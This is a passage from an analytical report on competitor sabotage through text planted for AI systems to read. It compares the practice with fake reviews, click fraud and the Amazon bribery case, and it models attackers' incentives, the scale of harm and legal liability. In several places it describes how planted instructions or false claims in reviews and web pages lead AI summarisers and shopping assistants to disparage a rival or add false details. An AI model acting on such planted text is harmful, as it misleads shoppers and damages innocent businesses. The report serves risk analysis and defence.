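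One way to reduce the danger is to cancel the benefit of cheating without punishing the apparent beneficiary, as Google did when it changed Penguin in 2016. But this deters cheats less, because those who get caught lose only the advantage and can try again.

Operators of AI systems face the same choice when they find planted text. Ignoring the text protects everyone else from its effects. Punishing the person or business it favours makes sense only if the operator has good evidence of who wrote it. An employer usually has such evidence, because applicants submit their own résumés, but a shopping site can't assume that a seller wrote every review that praises its product.

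### How planted text compares

| Method | Access the attacker needs | Main cost | Records that could identify the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking on adverts | A web browser | Hours of work, or software | The search engine's logs and the attacker's devices |
| Imitation adverts | An advertising account | Fees for the adverts | The account and its payments |
| Threat to a publisher | The publisher's email address | Almost nothing, unless the attacker carries it out | The email and the bitcoin address |
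| Spam links | Websites that can hold links | Creating or buying the links | The links are public, but the buyer's name is not |
| False copyright notices | A free account or an email address | Time spent on forms | The notices and account records |
| Planted text | Somewhere to publish that an AI system reads | Writing the text | The account or website that published it |

None of the older methods needed inside access, so planted text doesn't give outsiders a new power, but it may let them do more with less work. Each fraudulent click costs the victim money once, and the jury heard that WickFire's attackers had spent months on 4,080 of them. A single planted review could affect a shopping site's summary every time the site generates one, until somebody removes the review. However, a model may ignore planted text even if no filter catches it, whereas a search engine charges for every fake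 click it fails to detect.

Planted text leaves records like those that identified the people who attacked the T-shirt sellers, at least when somebody posts it from an account on a large platform. But most of the people known to have planted text were easy to identify because they were promoting themselves. Search Engine Journal (2026) reports that Nikkei Asia found hidden prompts in academic preprints by researchers at 14 institutions in eight countries. A Stanford researcher, Ya'el Courtney, found others in applications for a laboratory job. In both cases the documents carried their authors' names. Text that attacks a competitor would name the victim and give no reason to suspect one competitor over another, so tracing it could be as hard as finding out who paid for a spam link.

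Victims of the older methods were also more likely to notice the attack. Advertisers pay for fraudulent clicks and can see them in their accounts, and a shop can search for its own pages and find them missing. But the maker of the Birch kettle isn't charged when a summary calls its product slow to boil, and might blame the lost sales on its price.

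## Sabotage in reviews and online marketplaces

Fake reviews are the closest precedent for the planted kettle review, because the attacker needs only an account and a review form. Businesses use fake reviews to praise themselves and to disparage rivals. The writers hide their identities, so researchers have had to infer sabotage from patterns in thousands of reviews or find the places where sellers buy fakes.

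### Hotels with a competitor next door

*Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) compared reviews of 2,931 US hotels on TripAdvisor and Expedia, collected in October 2011. Anyone could post on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked at least one night at the hotel through Expedia in the previous six months. Posting a fake review on Expedia therefore meant paying for a room and leaving a credit card record.

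For each hotel, the researchers subtracted the share of one- and two-star reviews on Expedia from the share on TripAdvisor. A bad hotel should do badly on both sites, so the subtraction removes most of the effect of quality. But TripAdvisor's reviewers were harsher in general, so a gap at one hotel doesn't prove that it received fake reviews. The researchers therefore tested whether the gap was wider at hotels whose neighbours had more reason to post them.

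The researchers expected owners with few hotels to cheat most, because a fake review helps only one hotel but getting caught can hurt every hotel the owner has. After an executive at one Irish hotel solicited favourable reviews, TripAdvisor also removed reviews of other hotels in the same group.

| Neighbour within 500 metres | Increase in the gap, compared with an isolated hotel | Extra bad reviews per 120 |
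|---|---|---|
| Chain hotel whose owner has several hotels | 0.4 points | 0.5 |
| Chain hotel with a small owner | 3.0 points | 3.6 |
| Independent hotel with a small owner | 4.7 points | 5.6 |

The average hotel had 120 TripAdvisor reviews, about 30 of them with one or two stars. Having a small independent rival next door was associated with about six more of these low-rated reviews. If all six gave one star, they would lower the average hotel's rating from 3.52 to 3.40. The extra 1.7 percentage points for an independent neighbour is the least certain part of the estimate, since chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7 per cent of the time.

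Mayzlin and colleagues looked separately for self-promotion in five-star reviews. They estimated that an independent hotel with a small owner had about seven more fake five-star reviews than a chain hotel with a large owner.

TripAdvisor's users may like independent hotels more than the other site's users do, which would explain the extra five-star reviews without any cheating. A difference in taste explains the bad reviews less well, since TripAdvisor's users would have to dislike a hotel because of who owns the one next door, which guests can rarely see. Adjusting for hotels' age, class and location roughly halved the five-star differences but left most of the neighbour effects intact. The evidence for sabotage is therefore stronger than the evidence for self-promotion, even though self-promotion sounds more likely.

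The method cannot identify individual fake reviews, so a hotel could not use it to prove an attack. It also cannot estimate the total number of fakes, because it measures only how many more of them smaller competitors post than large chains, which may post some too.

### Restaurant reviews that Yelp filtered out

Yelp's software filters out reviews that it classes as suspicious. In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Luca and Zervas (2016) used these reviews, about 16 per cent of the restaurant reviews they studied, as a stand-in for fakes. They examined which restaurants received them and linked the unfavourable ones to competition, as Mayzlin and colleagues had done for hotels.

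This method depends on Yelp's filter, which could flag a real review from an angry first-time reviewer as fake and will miss convincing fakes. These errors would create a false link with competition only if they were more common where restaurants are close together, which could happen if, for example, busy districts attract more visitors who write one review and never return. The hotel study doesn't depend on a filter, so the two studies together are stronger evidence than they would be if both did.

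### Five-star reviews for sale

For *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021) sent research assistants into Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers, and recorded about 1,500 products between October 2019 and June 2020. On an average day they could find about 23 such groups, with around 16,000 members each. A reviewer bought the product, posted a five-star review and received a refund from the seller. For about 15 per cent of the products, the seller also offered a payment, on average $6.24.

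These products received roughly twice as many reviews per week after the recruiting began. Their average weekly rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, then fell back within two to four weeks. Amazon deleted about half of the products' reviews, but took more than 100 days on average.

Sellers who bought fake reviews might also have cut prices or bought adverts, so higher sales alone wouldn't show that the reviews worked. He and colleagues separated these causes by using a short period when Amazon deleted reviews in bulk. Sellers who had bought fake reviews just before this period behaved like the other buyers, but their ratings got no boost and their products sold less well. The researchers measured sales by Amazon's sales rank, where one product can rise only if others fall, so honest competitors lost places to products with fake reviews.

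The study covers only self-promotion, because the researchers chose products whose own sellers were asking for positive reviews. It therefore can't show how often sellers pay for attacks on one another. It does show that requiring a purchase, as Expedia does, doesn't stop fake reviews, because these reviewers bought the products. Comparing an open site with a purchase-only site would therefore not work for Amazon. If some hotels also faked bookings on Expedia, the hotel study probably underestimates cheating.

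### What an attack costs

Sherry He and colleagues argue that Amazon sellers have little reason to buy bad reviews of competitors. When a seller buys a fake review of its own product, it refunds the reviewer, but it has already received most of that money through Amazon as an ordinary sale. If the reviewer bought a competitor's product instead, the competitor would receive that money. For a product that sells for $25 and costs $15 to make, a fake review costs its seller about $19 in all. Each genuine sale earns $8, so the seller needs two or three extra sales to break even.

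An attacker who buys a rival's $25 product to leave a bad review would spend about $27 with tax and fees, because the rival keeps the purchase money. The bigger obstacle is that customers who reject the rival may buy from any other seller. If they divide equally among ten sellers, including the attacker, the rival has to lose about 34 sales before the attacker breaks even.

Hotels are different because a TripAdvisor review is free and a guest put off one hotel may well choose the one next door. The hotel study includes a mathematical model with only two competitors. In it, the amount of effort that hotel A puts into attacking hotel B is

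*p* / (2*γt*)

where *p* is A's price, *γ* is the damage to A if somebody catches it, and *t* is how strongly guests prefer one hotel for reasons other than quality. The formula for self-praise is the same, with its own figure for the damage. With only two hotels, harming B brings A as many guests as an equal improvement in A's own reputation, so the choice between them depends on which is riskier. Adding more competitors makes attacks less attractive, because the attacker has to share the benefit.

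Sometimes attacking a competitor would be unprofitable even if it cost nothing. Mayzlin and colleagues point out that a reader interested in one book on a subject may buy another, so an author could lose sales by driving readers away from a competing title.

The argument about cost rests on two assumptions, that the attacker can't get the purchase money back and that a bad review makes the rival only slightly less popular. An attack that gets the rival suspended could be worth far more to the attacker.

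### The Amazon bribery case

In September 2020, US prosecutors charged six people with conspiring to pay more than $100,000 in bribes to at least ten Amazon employees and contractors. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Six indicted in connection with multi-million dollar scheme to bribe Amazon employees* (2020), the defendants advised businesses that sold through Amazon, and some also sold goods there themselves. Much of the scheme consisted of getting suspended sellers and products reinstated, including electronics reported as flammable.

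The indictment also alleged that the bribed insiders helped attack competitors by sharing information about competitors' revenues and suppliers, suspending competitors' accounts, and supplying details of Amazon's algorithms that let the consultants flood competitors' listings with false bad reviews.

Later court proceedings confirmed some of this. In their plea agreements, Joseph Nilsen and Kristen Leccese admitted conspiring to pay bribes to manipulate reviews and attack other merchants, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Two New Yorkers plead guilty in scheme to bribe Amazon employees*. Amazon also suspended one competitor because of a false intellectual property complaint from Hadis Nuhanovic and others in the scheme, according to the announcement of Nuhanovic's sentence, *Amazon seller and consultant sentenced to 20 months in prison*.

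The IRS's *Final two U.S. based defendants in Amazon bribery case sentenced* (2023) gives the remaining sentences:

| Defendant | Sentenced | Sentence | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rohit Kadimisetty | February 2022 | 10 months in prison | $50,000 |
| Hadis Nuhanovic | February 2023 | 20 months in prison | None reported, but forfeited $100,000 |
| Ephraim Rosenberg | July 2023 | 2 years' probation, with 1 year of home confinement | $100,000 |
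| Joseph Nilsen | September 2023 | 18 months in prison | $20,000 |
| Kristen Leccese | September 2023 | 2 years' probation, with 6 months of home confinement | $4,000 |

The sixth defendant, Nishad Kunju, was still a fugitive in India in September 2023. Nuhanovic's and Nilsen's prison sentences also covered false tax returns, so they don't show what a court would impose for attacking competitors alone.

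Prosecutors valued the scheme's competitive benefit at more than $100 million. That figure reflects sales by the reinstated merchants and products, not rivals' losses. The announcements contain no estimate of those losses, and the restitution listed in them went to the tax authorities.

The case is strong evidence that sellers will pay consultants who attack competitors, and that one of those attacks got a competitor suspended. It is of little use for estimating how common sabotage is, because few sellers can bribe a platform's staff. A business without contacts inside the platform would have to fool it from outside.

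### Praise that gets a rival suspended

Zac Plansky sold rifle scopes and other weapons accessories on Amazon. According to Newser's *Forget the Police. Amazon Court Is the One to Fear*, a summary of Josh Dzieza's investigation in The Verge, he reported suspicious five-star reviews of one scope as fake. Two weeks later, Amazon accused him of manipulating reviews and took action against his listings. Longreads' *Amazon frown* (2019) quotes Dzieza calling the praise a "five-star bomb", a tactic that arose from Amazon's crackdown on fake reviews.

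This is false-flag sabotage, like pointing spam links at a competitor. Amazon had some reason for suspicion, since the sellers in the Facebook groups were buying positive reviews of their own products. Plansky had reported the reviews himself, as an honest seller should, but a dishonest one who feared being caught might do the same.

An attacker who posts false-flag praise still has to buy the rival's product if the review requires a purchase, but getting the rival suspended stops all its sales, at least for a while.

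Such attacks are hard to confirm, as a more recent complaint shows. PPC Land's *Amazon blocks UK seller's whole account 3 days after reinstating the listing* reports that an anonymous seller blamed a competitor for a series of orders, refund requests, one-star ratings and false complaints of counterfeiting in summer 2026. Amazon suspended the product, reinstated it after the seller supplied invoices, then suspended the whole account. The seller believed the competitor was sending some of the goods to its own customers. If so, the competitor was recovering part of the cost, which weakens the argument that attacks on Amazon are too expensive.

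But an Amazon employee who answered the complaint said a possible reason for the suspension was that some brands require sellers to have written permission, and an invoice shows only that the goods are genuine. Nobody has publicly confirmed either explanation. The employee also said they had "almost zero ability to assist" with the buyers' behaviour because they had limited access to information about it, so a seller who suspects sabotage may be appealing to someone who can't see the evidence.

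Sebastian Joseph, whose company manages Amazon accounts for sellers, gave a similar account that August. He argued that attackers can get a listing suppressed because Amazon's software reacts to claims in reviews without checking whether they are true. PPC Land notes that Amazon has not confirmed this and that Joseph inferred it from what happened to sellers.

### Threats from customers

Some people threaten to leave a bad review to get money. PPC Land describes Amazon buyers who demand a refund and threaten one-star feedback if the seller refuses. Unlike a competitor, these buyers gain nothing from the seller's decline. Like the people who threaten AdSense publishers, they can get money without carrying out the threat.

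Small sellers are more vulnerable because Amazon may suspend a seller when more than 1 per cent of orders lead to negative feedback, a guarantee claim or a disputed card payment. A seller with 100 orders would exceed that limit with two bad ratings, while one with 10,000 orders would need 101. Giving in to a threat is also risky, because Amazon's rules forbid sellers to make such settlements, even when the buyer proposes them.

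In July 2025, Amazon began letting buyers leave a star rating for a seller without a written comment. It also closed the usual appeal route for these ratings, so sellers must use a process that requires more evidence. Without a comment, a seller has no written claims to rebut and less evidence to show that a one-star rating is false.

### Removal figures and AI-written reviews

Platforms publish large enforcement figures, but these don't separate attacks from self-promotion. Amazon (2024) says it took action against 58 "bad actors" in the US in 2023, which included filing 14 new lawsuits. One case concerned a network of more than 20 websites that offered refunds for five-star reviews. *How Amazon Sellers Are Still Gaming Reviews Without Getting Banned*, from the podcast for online sellers My Wife Quit Her Job, reports that Amazon said it had blocked 250 million fake reviews in 2025 before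 they appeared. Such a figure could rise because there are more fakes, because detection has improved, or both, and it doesn't measure how many fakes got through.

Lawsuits have not ended the trade in paid reviews. The podcast reports that some sites stay online because Amazon can't enforce its US judgments in India or Bangladesh. The marketing agency beBOLD Digital describes a lawsuit over a site that advertised verified Amazon reviews at $30 each, or $25 each for orders of more than 100, and ratings without text from $18. The agency calls the offer a menu for "manufacturing social proof", which suggests that most customers wanted to promote themselves.

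AI can write such reviews easily. The Chinese software company used it to mass-produce fake reviews with a rival's product name. How much this helps a saboteur depends on the site. In the model of hotel reviews, each fake is harder to produce than the last, partly because the thirtieth has to sound different from the 29 before it. A language model removes much of that effort, which matters most on a site where posting is free. Where the reviewer has to buy the product, writing is not the main expense. In the $25 example, an attack would still cost about $27 even if the text were free.

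AI also weakens detectors that look for telltale wording. Mayzlin and colleagues already had doubts about these detectors in 2014. In one study they discuss, fake hotel reviews contained fewer details about room layout, but the researchers had hired writers who had never visited the hotels. A real saboteur could easily add such details. The location and ownership of nearby competitors are much harder to fake, so Mayzlin and colleagues suggest that detectors take them into account.

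### One hostile review in an AI summary

A single one-star review barely affects an average based on many ratings. Added to 120 reviews averaging 3.52, it lowers the average to 3.50. It can have more effect on a written summary, which either includes a claim or omits it. If a three-sentence summary mentions one guest's report of bedbugs, that report may take up a third of what a traveller reads. If the summary omits the report, the hostile review has less effect than it would on a reader who scrolled through the reviews.

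The design of the summariser therefore matters more than the number of stars. Apple's system for app reviews selects popular topics, so it would probably leave out one unusual complaint, though the complaint might appear in the summary if several fake reviews repeated it. A system meant to warn customers about rare but serious dangers has to give weight to single reports. This helps customers when a report of bedbugs is true, but it also gives a saboteur more influence.

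Summaries also remove information that helps readers judge a review. In the hotel study, people who had posted only once wrote 23 per cent of the TripAdvisor reviews, and about 24 per cent of theirs were bad, compared with 16 per cent overall. Many of these bad reviews presumably came from honest guests who wrote because their stay was unusually bad. Still, a careful reader might be wary of a harsh review from an account with no history. Readers can't tell from a summary such as "some guests report bedbugs" that the complaint came from a single new account.

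The fake-review studies described here examined ratings and individual reviews, so none of them measured these effects. The experiments on planted instructions show that models can add a false detail to a summary, but an ordinary fake complaint contains no instruction to the model. To measure its influence, researchers could have a model summarize the same reviews many times, with and without one false complaint, and count how often the complaint appears. They would also have to show readers the summaries and the original reviews to find out which puts more people off the hotel.

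A site could let its summariser read only reviews from confirmed customers, so that an attacker would have to pay for the product or room before posting a hostile review. But that would exclude many honest opinions. The hotels in the 2011 data had nearly three times as many reviews on TripAdvisor as on Expedia. A single customer could also misrepresent a hotel more easily if its summary drew on fewer reviews.

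## Who gains from sabotage, and how much to expect

A seller who plants text usually gains more by praising its own product than by attacking a rival's, because customers who abandon the rival may buy from someone else.

### Where the lost sales go

Suppose planted text costs the maker of the Birch kettle 30 sales a month. Assume that those 30 customers all buy another kettle and spread evenly over the other sellers. With *n* sellers in the market, including the Birch's maker, the attacker gains this many sales:

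30 / (*n* − 1)

If the attacker instead wins 30 sales by praising its own kettle, it gains 30 whatever *n* is.

| Sellers in the market | Attacker's gain from sabotage | Gain to sellers who did nothing | Gain from self-promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 3 | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 22.5 | 30 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 26.7 | 30 |

If one of ten sellers sabotages another, the attacker does all the work and takes all the risk, but the other eight get most of the benefit. Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, made this argument about lobbying and concluded that sabotage is a "small number" phenomenon, meaning it is more likely when there are few competitors.

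The model's weakest assumption is that customers spread evenly. People who give up on the best-known kettle are more likely to buy the second best known than the ninth, so the runner-up gains more from attacking the leader than the formula implies. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015), a survey of the economic research, explains that the most able contestant is usually the main target for a similar reason. If one rival is going to beat everybody else, harming any of the others doesn't improve your chances of winning.

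AI assistants could increase this gain. A shopper choosing from a list of ten kettles might pick any of them, but an agent that buys the top-ranked kettle will buy the second if something removes the first. The runner-up among ten sellers then has almost as much reason to attack as one of only two sellers, but it has to know that it is the runner-up. A kettle maker can find out by asking the assistant repeatedly, while a job candidate ranked eleventh for ten interview places can't.

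An attacker can also avoid helping bystanders by attacking all of its rivals. *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities* (2024) models a contest in which each person's chance of winning is their score divided by the total of all scores. If ten people have 10 points each, each has a 10 per cent chance. Someone who lowers one rival's score by 5 points raises their own chance to 10.5 per cent, and doing this to all nine rivals raises it to 18.2 per cent. The ninth attack adds nearly three times as much as the first, so anyone who finds it worthwhile to attack the last rival should attack them all.

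Attacking nine rivals normally takes about nine times as much effort as attacking one. With planted text it may take no more, because a single passage can disparage every competitor. Nestaas and colleagues tested a plugin description that did this. The formula is therefore a better guide to attacks on a single business than to accusations against a whole market.

### Attacks in elections

Nobody has tested this argument on planted text, but there is good evidence from political advertising. Gandhi, Iorio and Urban (2016), in *Negative Advertising and Political Competition*, studied television adverts in 343 US primaries, the elections in which parties choose their candidates. The races were for Congress and state governorships in 2002, 2004 and 2008, and the number of candidates per race varied widely.

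Adverts were more than twice as likely to attack an opponent in races with two serious candidates as in races with more. In races with five or more, purely negative adverts almost disappeared. The researchers counted candidates as serious if they won at least 10 per cent of the vote. This could exaggerate the effect, since a successful attack might push a third candidate below 10 per cent and make the race look like a two-candidate one. Counting everyone on the ballot avoids this problem, and adverts in two-candidate races were still about one and a half times as likely to be negative.

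*Positive Spillovers from Negative Campaigning*, by Galasso, Nannicini and Nunnari, reports an experiment on who benefits from an attack, run during the 2015 race for mayor of Cava de' Tirreni, Italy. The researchers worked with one of the three main candidates, whose volunteers took a positive message to a third of the town's 55 precincts and a message attacking the incumbent to another third, and left the rest alone. The attack raised the vote share of the third main candidate, who had no part in it, by 3.7 percentage points.

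The researchers then ran an online survey about an invented election, to remove the effects of ideology and tactical voting. An attack advert raised the uninvolved candidate's share by 17.1 points and had little effect on its target. The attacker lost votes, partly because people saw the attacker as less cooperative and more extreme. So an attack can leave the attacker worse off, which the kettle formula doesn't account for.

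Someone who plants text anonymously may escape this backlash. Galasso and colleagues cite research showing that attack adverts provoke less backlash when independent groups run them than when candidates do. Since 2002, US law has required candidates to say in their adverts that they approve the message, a rule meant to discourage attacks. An AI-written summary includes no such statement from whoever planted a claim in it.

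### How well the argument fits fake reviews and adverts

The hotel evidence fits well, because a hotel's closest competitor is often next door. Mayzlin and colleagues estimated six extra bad reviews and seven extra five-star reviews, which suggests that sabotage can be nearly as common as self-promotion when rivals are few and close. The two estimates have different baselines, so they don't give an exact ratio of sabotage to self-promotion.

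The researchers expected more fake reviews from owners who run their own hotels, because they keep the profits. A manager employed by a large company gains little from a fake review and could be punished for it. For the same reasons, planted text that attacks a rival is more likely to come from the owner of a small business than from an employee of a large one.

The false copyright notices fit less well, because the online T-shirt market has many sellers and removing one should do little for any particular competitor. But the mass attack that Google sued over makes more sense under the model in which each attack is worth more than the last, since the notices were easy to send and could remove much of the competition.

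The bribes at Amazon also show that sabotage can happen in a crowded market, though they bought much more than bad reviews. If a rival loses 1,000 sales to a suspension instead of 30, each of the other nine sellers gains about 111. Attackers can therefore profit in larger markets if they can get a platform to remove a competitor completely.

The web scans miss some planted text, but their results also fit the argument. Nearly all the planted text they found that aimed to affect a reputation promoted its author.

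### What an attack costs the attacker

Planting text costs very little. Mayzlin and colleagues noted that people on the website Fiverr offered to write positive or negative hotel reviews for $5. In their view, the main drawback of posting a fake review is the risk of public exposure, which can bring fines, lawsuits and penalties from the review site. In 2009 a cosmetic surgery company, Lifestyle Lift, agreed to pay $300,000 to settle claims over fake reviews of itself.

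Suppose a kettle seller earns $8 per sale, pays $5 for the injected text and has a 1 per cent chance of a $5,000 penalty. The expected penalty is $50, so the attack must bring in more than $55 to be profitable. With one competitor, the seller gains 30 sales, worth $240, and makes a profit of $185. With nine competitors, the seller gains about $27 in sales and loses $28 overall. Under these assumptions, attacks are profitable only in markets with five sellers or fewer, while self-promotion with the same costs makes $185 regardless of the number of competitors.

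The attacker's profit depends much more on the risk of exposure than on the price of writing. If AI tools removed the $5 writing charge, an attacker in the market of ten would still lose $23. If instead the chance of a penalty fell from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the total cost would fall to $10 and the attack would earn about $17. With a penalty as large as Lifestyle Lift's, even a 0.1 per cent risk would cost $300 on average, enough to deter an attacker with only one competitor.

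Sabotage is most profitable in markets where the victim can most easily guess who did it. If a town has two plumbers and somebody plants a false accusation against one, the other is the obvious suspect. But an unhappy customer could also have done it, and the satellite phone case shows how hard it can be to prove that a competitor was responsible. If a journalist or platform investigates, the accusation can also draw attention to the business that planted it, and people who discover the planted text may distrust everything else that business has published.

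### Motives other than taking customers

A fixed prize gives contestants a stronger reason to attack, because one person's loss improves somebody else's chances. The motive grows with the gap between winning and losing. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe research on Spanish football after the league raised the reward for a win from two points to three. Teams fielded more attackers, but also more defenders, and committed more fouls. Promotions, research grants and elections are similar contests. Most US general elections have only two serious candidates, which may help explain the amount of negative advertising. Gandhi and colleagues cite a media analysis company that classed 80 per cent of political adverts in the 2009–10 election cycle as negative.

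Lawsuits are an extreme case because, as in a market with only two competitors, weakening one side's position helps the other. A litigant therefore has the same incentives as an attacker in such a market, even if they don't think of planting text as an attack.

The number of competitors doesn't matter to someone acting out of spite, because the harm is itself the reward. Chowdhury and Gürtler define sabotage as an attempt to gain something, so they don't count spite, though the victim suffers the same loss. They also describe a laboratory experiment in which participants earned a fixed wage but could see how they ranked against one another. Some still paid to damage other people's results. Professional rivals might also attack one another over status, even when no money is at stake.

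In extortion, by contrast, the money comes from the victim. If one in 500 businesses paid a $5,000 demand, the extortionist would earn an average of $10 per threatening email. AI assistants could make such threats more frightening, since a business can't easily check what the assistants are telling millions of people about it.

### Why several attackers can leave everyone worse off

Suppose the Alder and the Birch are the only two kettles on sale and each sells 100 a month. Either maker can plant text that puts 30 customers off the other's kettle. Twenty of them switch to the attacker's product, and the other ten buy no kettle.

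| | Birch's maker does nothing | Birch's maker attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder's maker does nothing** | Alder 100, Birch 100 | Alder 70, Birch 120 |
| **Alder's maker attacks** | Alder 120, Birch 70 | Alder 90, Birch 90 |

The makers of the Alder and the Birch each sell 20 more kettles by attacking, whatever the other does. If both attack, they sell 90 each instead of the 100 each they could have sold if neither had. Nestaas and colleagues observed the same prisoner's dilemma among their product listings.

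Total sales fall because ten customers in each attack stop buying. If they all bought the other kettle instead, each maker would end up with 100 sales and lose only the cost of the attacks. Firms that compete for years can sometimes avoid such a conflict by threatening to retaliate, but that is difficult when nobody knows who planted the text.

Sabotage can also discourage good work. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe research in which strong contestants stay out of a contest, or avoid an early lead, because they expect the others to attack them. A small company might similarly have less reason to make the best kettle if that made it the main target. However, some attacks help other people. The survey's example is exposing a politician's lies, which harms the politician but helps voters. A true report that the Birch leaks would likewise help shoppers, even if it came from the maker of the Alder.

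### Why operators spend too little on protection

Suppose a defence would cost the shopping site $100,000 a year. It would save the site $30,000 in lost business and kettle makers $400,000 in lost sales. The defence is worth more than four times what it costs, but the site would lose $70,000 by paying for it. A site that cares only about profit won't install it unless the kettle makers pay for it or can make the site pay for their losses.

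The site may earn about as much after an attack as before it. If it takes a 10 per cent commission and a shopper buys a $40 Alder instead of a $40 Birch, the site gets $4 either way. Its losses grow only if shoppers start to distrust its summaries or sellers leave.

Operators pay for defences that protect their users, and some of these also help outsiders. For example, training a model to ignore instructions in web pages makes it less likely to steal a user's files or disparage another company's product. Operators are likely to underinvest most in measures that mainly help outsiders, such as processing every review separately, checking a sample of rejected applicants, or answering complaints from businesses that aren't customers.

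Operators can also make attacks less rewarding. The most obvious method in the economic literature is to reduce the gap between the prizes for winning and losing. A shopping site could recommend three suitable kettles instead of one, so that a seller would gain less by knocking a rival out of first place. But Chowdhury and Gürtler point out that a smaller gap also gives contestants less reason to do good work. The best kettle would get fewer extra sales for being best, and shoppers would have to make more of the choice themselves.

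### A rough estimate of scale

Planted text harms a chosen victim through an AI answer only if a system uses outside material to compare people, products or businesses, the material includes planted text, the text targets somebody, the model acts on it, and nobody catches the result in time. Multiplying the estimated number of such comparisons per year by the estimated probability of each later step gives the expected number of harmful answers per year.

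No public source measures most of these quantities, so every figure in the table is an assumption. Some of them have evidence behind them.

| Link in the chain | Low case | High case | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative answers a year that use outside text | 10 billion | 100 billion | 10 |
| Share that draw on planted text | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| Share of that text aimed at a chosen victim | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 1,000 |
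| Share of cases in which the model acts on it | 1% | 30% | 30 |
| Share of those that no human catches | 50% | 95% | 1.9 |
| **Harmful answers a year** | **0.05** | **2.85 million** | **57 million** |

The number of answers assumes that either 100 million or a billion people ask two such questions a week.

The estimate of the share of answers that draw on planted text starts from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, which found injections on one page in 124,000. At that rate, an assistant that read ten random pages per answer would encounter an injection about once in 12,400 answers. The low case assumes a much lower rate because assistants often read popular sites, and about half of the injections in the full collection were in technical headers, which a system that reads only a page's text never receives. The high case assumes that planted text is more common in reviews and product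 listings, and also counts false claims written for AI systems as planted text.

The share of injections aimed at a victim is the least certain figure. The large scan listed no category of attacks on rivals. A tenth of the injections were from websites trying to influence reputations, so even if 2 per cent of those were attacking someone, they would make up only about 0.2 per cent of the total. The low case is well below this limit. The high case allows for false reviews, which the scan couldn't detect and which the hotel study suggests can be common between close competitors.

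The low figure for models acting on the text is similar to the rates at which they followed prompts from real websites. The high figure reflects tests in which models accepted plausible but wrong details. Both figures for the last link are guesses, though the high one seems more realistic for private answers, because the victim never sees them.

In the low case, a harmful answer would occur about once every 20 years, which is practically no problem. In the high case, about one comparative answer in 35,000 would harm a chosen victim, or about 2.85 million answers a year. There would be far fewer victims than harmful answers, because one planted text can affect many answers. If each successful text affected 1,000 answers, about 2,850 texts a year would account for all 2.85 million.

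The truth is unlikely to be at either extreme, since that would require all five assumptions to be wrong in the same direction. The estimate could also be too low because it treats the links as independent. Attackers will tend to plant text where models are easy to influence and nobody checks the results, so they should succeed more often than an average model's behaviour suggests.

The share of text aimed at a victim affects the estimate most. Setting it to its low value, and everything else to its high value, would reduce the estimate from 2.85 million harmful answers a year to about 2,850. Changing only the share that humans miss, from 95 to 50 per cent, would still leave 1.5 million. Human checking would make a large difference only if it caught nearly everything. Better evidence about who plants text, and against whom, would therefore improve the estimate more than another test of how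 often models follow planted instructions.

The table doesn't cover hiring or the courts, where the success of an attack depends on different things. In a lawsuit, it depends mainly on whether anyone relies on an AI summary without checking it against the filing. In hiring, most victims would lose out to an applicant who used injected instructions to promote themselves. The table leaves out such cases because the applicant doesn't target a particular person.

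### Which case is more likely

The best reason to expect little sabotage by prompt injection is that false reviews already work, and a sensible saboteur would often choose them instead. A false review can mislead shoppers as well as AI systems, and it looks less suspicious than an injected instruction. Developers are also training models to ignore instructions in outside material, but a model can't ignore every complaint about a product.

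This argument predicts fewer planted instructions, but not necessarily fewer victims, because a lie can cost the Birch's maker the same sales.

Google found that attackers had made little use of the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025, which suggests that few thought them worth the effort. Some of the self-promotion was more sophisticated, including one prompt that appeared to come from an automated search optimization tool. Businesses may therefore already be able to buy software that plants praise for them. There is no comparable evidence of software for attacking competitors through AI assistants.

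The best reason to expect much more sabotage is that one text can affect many AI systems. In the market with ten sellers, the attack lost money because the attacker gained only 3.3 sales. If ten assistants read the same false page and the Birch lost 30 sales through each, the attacker would gain 33 sales, worth about $267, for the same $55. Sabotage could then be profitable even in fairly crowded markets. The risk of exposure may also be low, because victims seldom see the answers that harm them.

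Google expects more attacks, partly because AI agents reduce the work of writing them. That matters little to a business that is mainly worried about getting caught, but more to extortionists and people acting out of spite, who may want to target hundreds of victims and have less reputation to lose.

Nestaas and colleagues also argue that it is easier to attack competitors through language models than it was through traditional search engines. They knew of no clear way to lower a competitor's search ranking, apart from removing links to it or tricking the search engine into penalising it. But people had already used false copyright notices to get thousands of competitors' pages removed from Google's results, so the change may be smaller than they suggest.

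Planted instructions that target a particular rival will probably remain rare in large consumer markets, where promoting your own product is more profitable. False claims written for AI systems to read are a more likely form of sabotage, especially where only two or three local businesses compete, in elections and in personal disputes. If marketing firms began openly selling ways to make AI assistants describe a competitor badly, as some sold attacks on competitors' search rankings nearly twenty years ago, that would be a sign that the high case was becoming more realistic.

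## Who is legally responsible

Suppose the maker of the Alder kettle posts text on a review site, and a shopping assistant that reads the site then tells shoppers that the maker of the rival Birch kettle is a fraud. The Birch's maker could try to sue the Alder's maker, the company that runs the assistant, the developer of the language model behind it, or the review site. No court is known to have ruled on a case like this. The closest lawsuits concern older kinds of sabotage or accusations invented by a model, and most are at an early stage.

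| Possible defendant | Most likely claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The rival | Defamation or false advertising | Proving who wrote the text |
| The assistant's operator | Defamation | Proving fault and, in the US, a possible legal immunity |
| The model's developer | Negligence or product liability | These claims rarely cover a stranger's lost sales |
| The review site | Defamation | Immunity in the US, and protection until somebody complains in the EU |

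### Claims against the rival

If the review itself calls the Birch's maker a fraud, the rival has defamed the maker to anyone who reads the review, and the assistant's answer adds to the damage. US courts generally hold the author of a libel liable for repetition the author could reasonably expect, and someone who writes a libel for AI systems to read expects them to repeat it.

A hidden instruction is less straightforward, because no person reads the accusation until the assistant makes it. Courts hold anyone who deliberately gets another person to publish a libel responsible for it. The rival might argue that it only gave an order to a machine, but there is no obvious reason to be more lenient with someone who uses software.

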